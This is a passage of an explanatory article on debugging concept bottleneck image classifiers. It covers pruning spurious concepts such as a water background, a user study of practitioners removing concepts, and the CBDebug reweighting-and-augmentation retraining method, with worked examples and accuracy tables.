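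In those tests, the researchers knew which concept to prune. In a user study, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers had to work it out. For each of nine models, they saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and chose which to remove. They weren't told what was wrong with the training images or how well the model was doing. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds:

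| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Same number of concepts, chosen at random | 60.4% |
| Concepts chosen by participants | 71.9% |
| Concepts chosen using the test images | 74.0% |
| Fine-tuning on images like the test images | 82.4% |

Every participant improved accuracy on average, though only eight did so for all nine models. The comparison with random choices shows that their judgement mattered. But the test measured accuracy only on the affected class, so it would not show whether an edit made the model worse at recognising other classes.

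Pruning can work less well if the head also has a side channel, because information about dogs may remain there. In the tests with a known fault, pruning and rescaling raised accuracy by 5.8 points in the model with a side channel and 9.3 points in the one without. In the user study, the gains were almost the same for both models.

### Why the information can survive

Pruning changes only how the model uses a concept. The activations of other concepts stay the same, and they may contain the same information.

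Suppose a model separates waterbirds from land birds, and water in a picture raises its "water" activation by 1 and its "hooked beak" activation by 0.3. The weights for "waterbird" are 2 for "water" and 3 for "hooked beak". A lake then adds 2 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.9 to the waterbird score of a picture of a land bird. Deleting "water" reduces this to 0.9, but the lake still counts as evidence for a waterbird.

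Retraining the head on the same images can bring the fault back. If most waterbirds in the training set are pictured over water, using any activation that reveals the background still lowers the training loss. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, saw this happen in a Post-hoc CBM that relied on concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest". After these concepts were removed and the head was retrained, the model relied on "water" and "bamboo" instead.

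The same problem could affect methods that avoid retraining. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) use *influence functions*, which estimate how different training data would have changed a model. Both use them to approximate the extractor and head that would have resulted from training without a given concept. If the images are still biased, even a perfect estimate would produce a model that could still detect the background through other concepts.

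### Turning feedback into new training data

Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the unwanted concept no longer helps to predict the answer. An expert only has to mark the unwanted concepts. The method then has three steps before retraining:

1. **Label.** Use the CBM's own activations to record how strongly each training image shows the unwanted concepts.
2. **Reweight.** Give more weight to images that break the misleading pattern.
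3. **Augment.** Mix pictures of unwanted concepts into some of the images that follow the pattern, without changing the answer. For example, a waterbird over water might get some bamboo.

To find the weights, the method copies the data and shuffles the answers in the copy so that they no longer depend on the background. A classifier then estimates the probability η that an image's combination of answer and background comes from the shuffled copy, and the image's weight is η/(1 − η).

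Suppose there are 50 waterbirds, 45 of them over water, and 50 land birds, 45 of them over land. After shuffling, each of the four combinations occurs about 25 times. A waterbird over water gets a weight of 25/45 = 0.56, and one over land gets 25/5 = 5. The total weight of each combination is then 25, so the background does not predict the kind of bird in the weighted data.

The researchers tested two kinds of CBM. They retrained only the linear head of Post-hoc CBM, but retrained all of PIP-Net, which represents concepts by typical image patches instead of names. Six people marked the unwanted concepts. The table shows accuracy on the group of images the model classifies least accurately, such as land birds over water. MetaShift is a collection of everyday photographs grouped by what they show besides their main subject.

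| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts removed | Plain retraining | CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |

Removal alone made Post-hoc CBM worse, unlike in Yuksekgonul and colleagues' study. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the model had too few concepts (10 to 30) to perform well without the ones it relied on most. CBDebug's result on birds varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting without augmentation did slightly better there (55.6%).

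Whether CBDebug repairs the concepts depends on which parts of the model it retrains. In Post-hoc CBM, it retrains only the head, so the concept activations stay the same. If "duck-like body" partly tracks water, it still does after retraining, and the head can only learn to give it less weight. In PIP-Net, the concepts can change. After retraining, two concepts that had responded to bamboo were no longer among the most active, and features of birds took their place. PIP-Net's concepts have no labels to check against, so the evidence that they improved comes from such examples and from the gain in accuracy.

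A language model can replace the expert when concepts have names. With a language model's feedback, CBDebug raised Post-hoc CBM's worst-group accuracy on the bird dataset to 58.3%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

Wrong feedback can undo these gains. Experts can also only accept or reject a concept for the whole task, so they cannot tell the model to ignore water for one species and use it for another.
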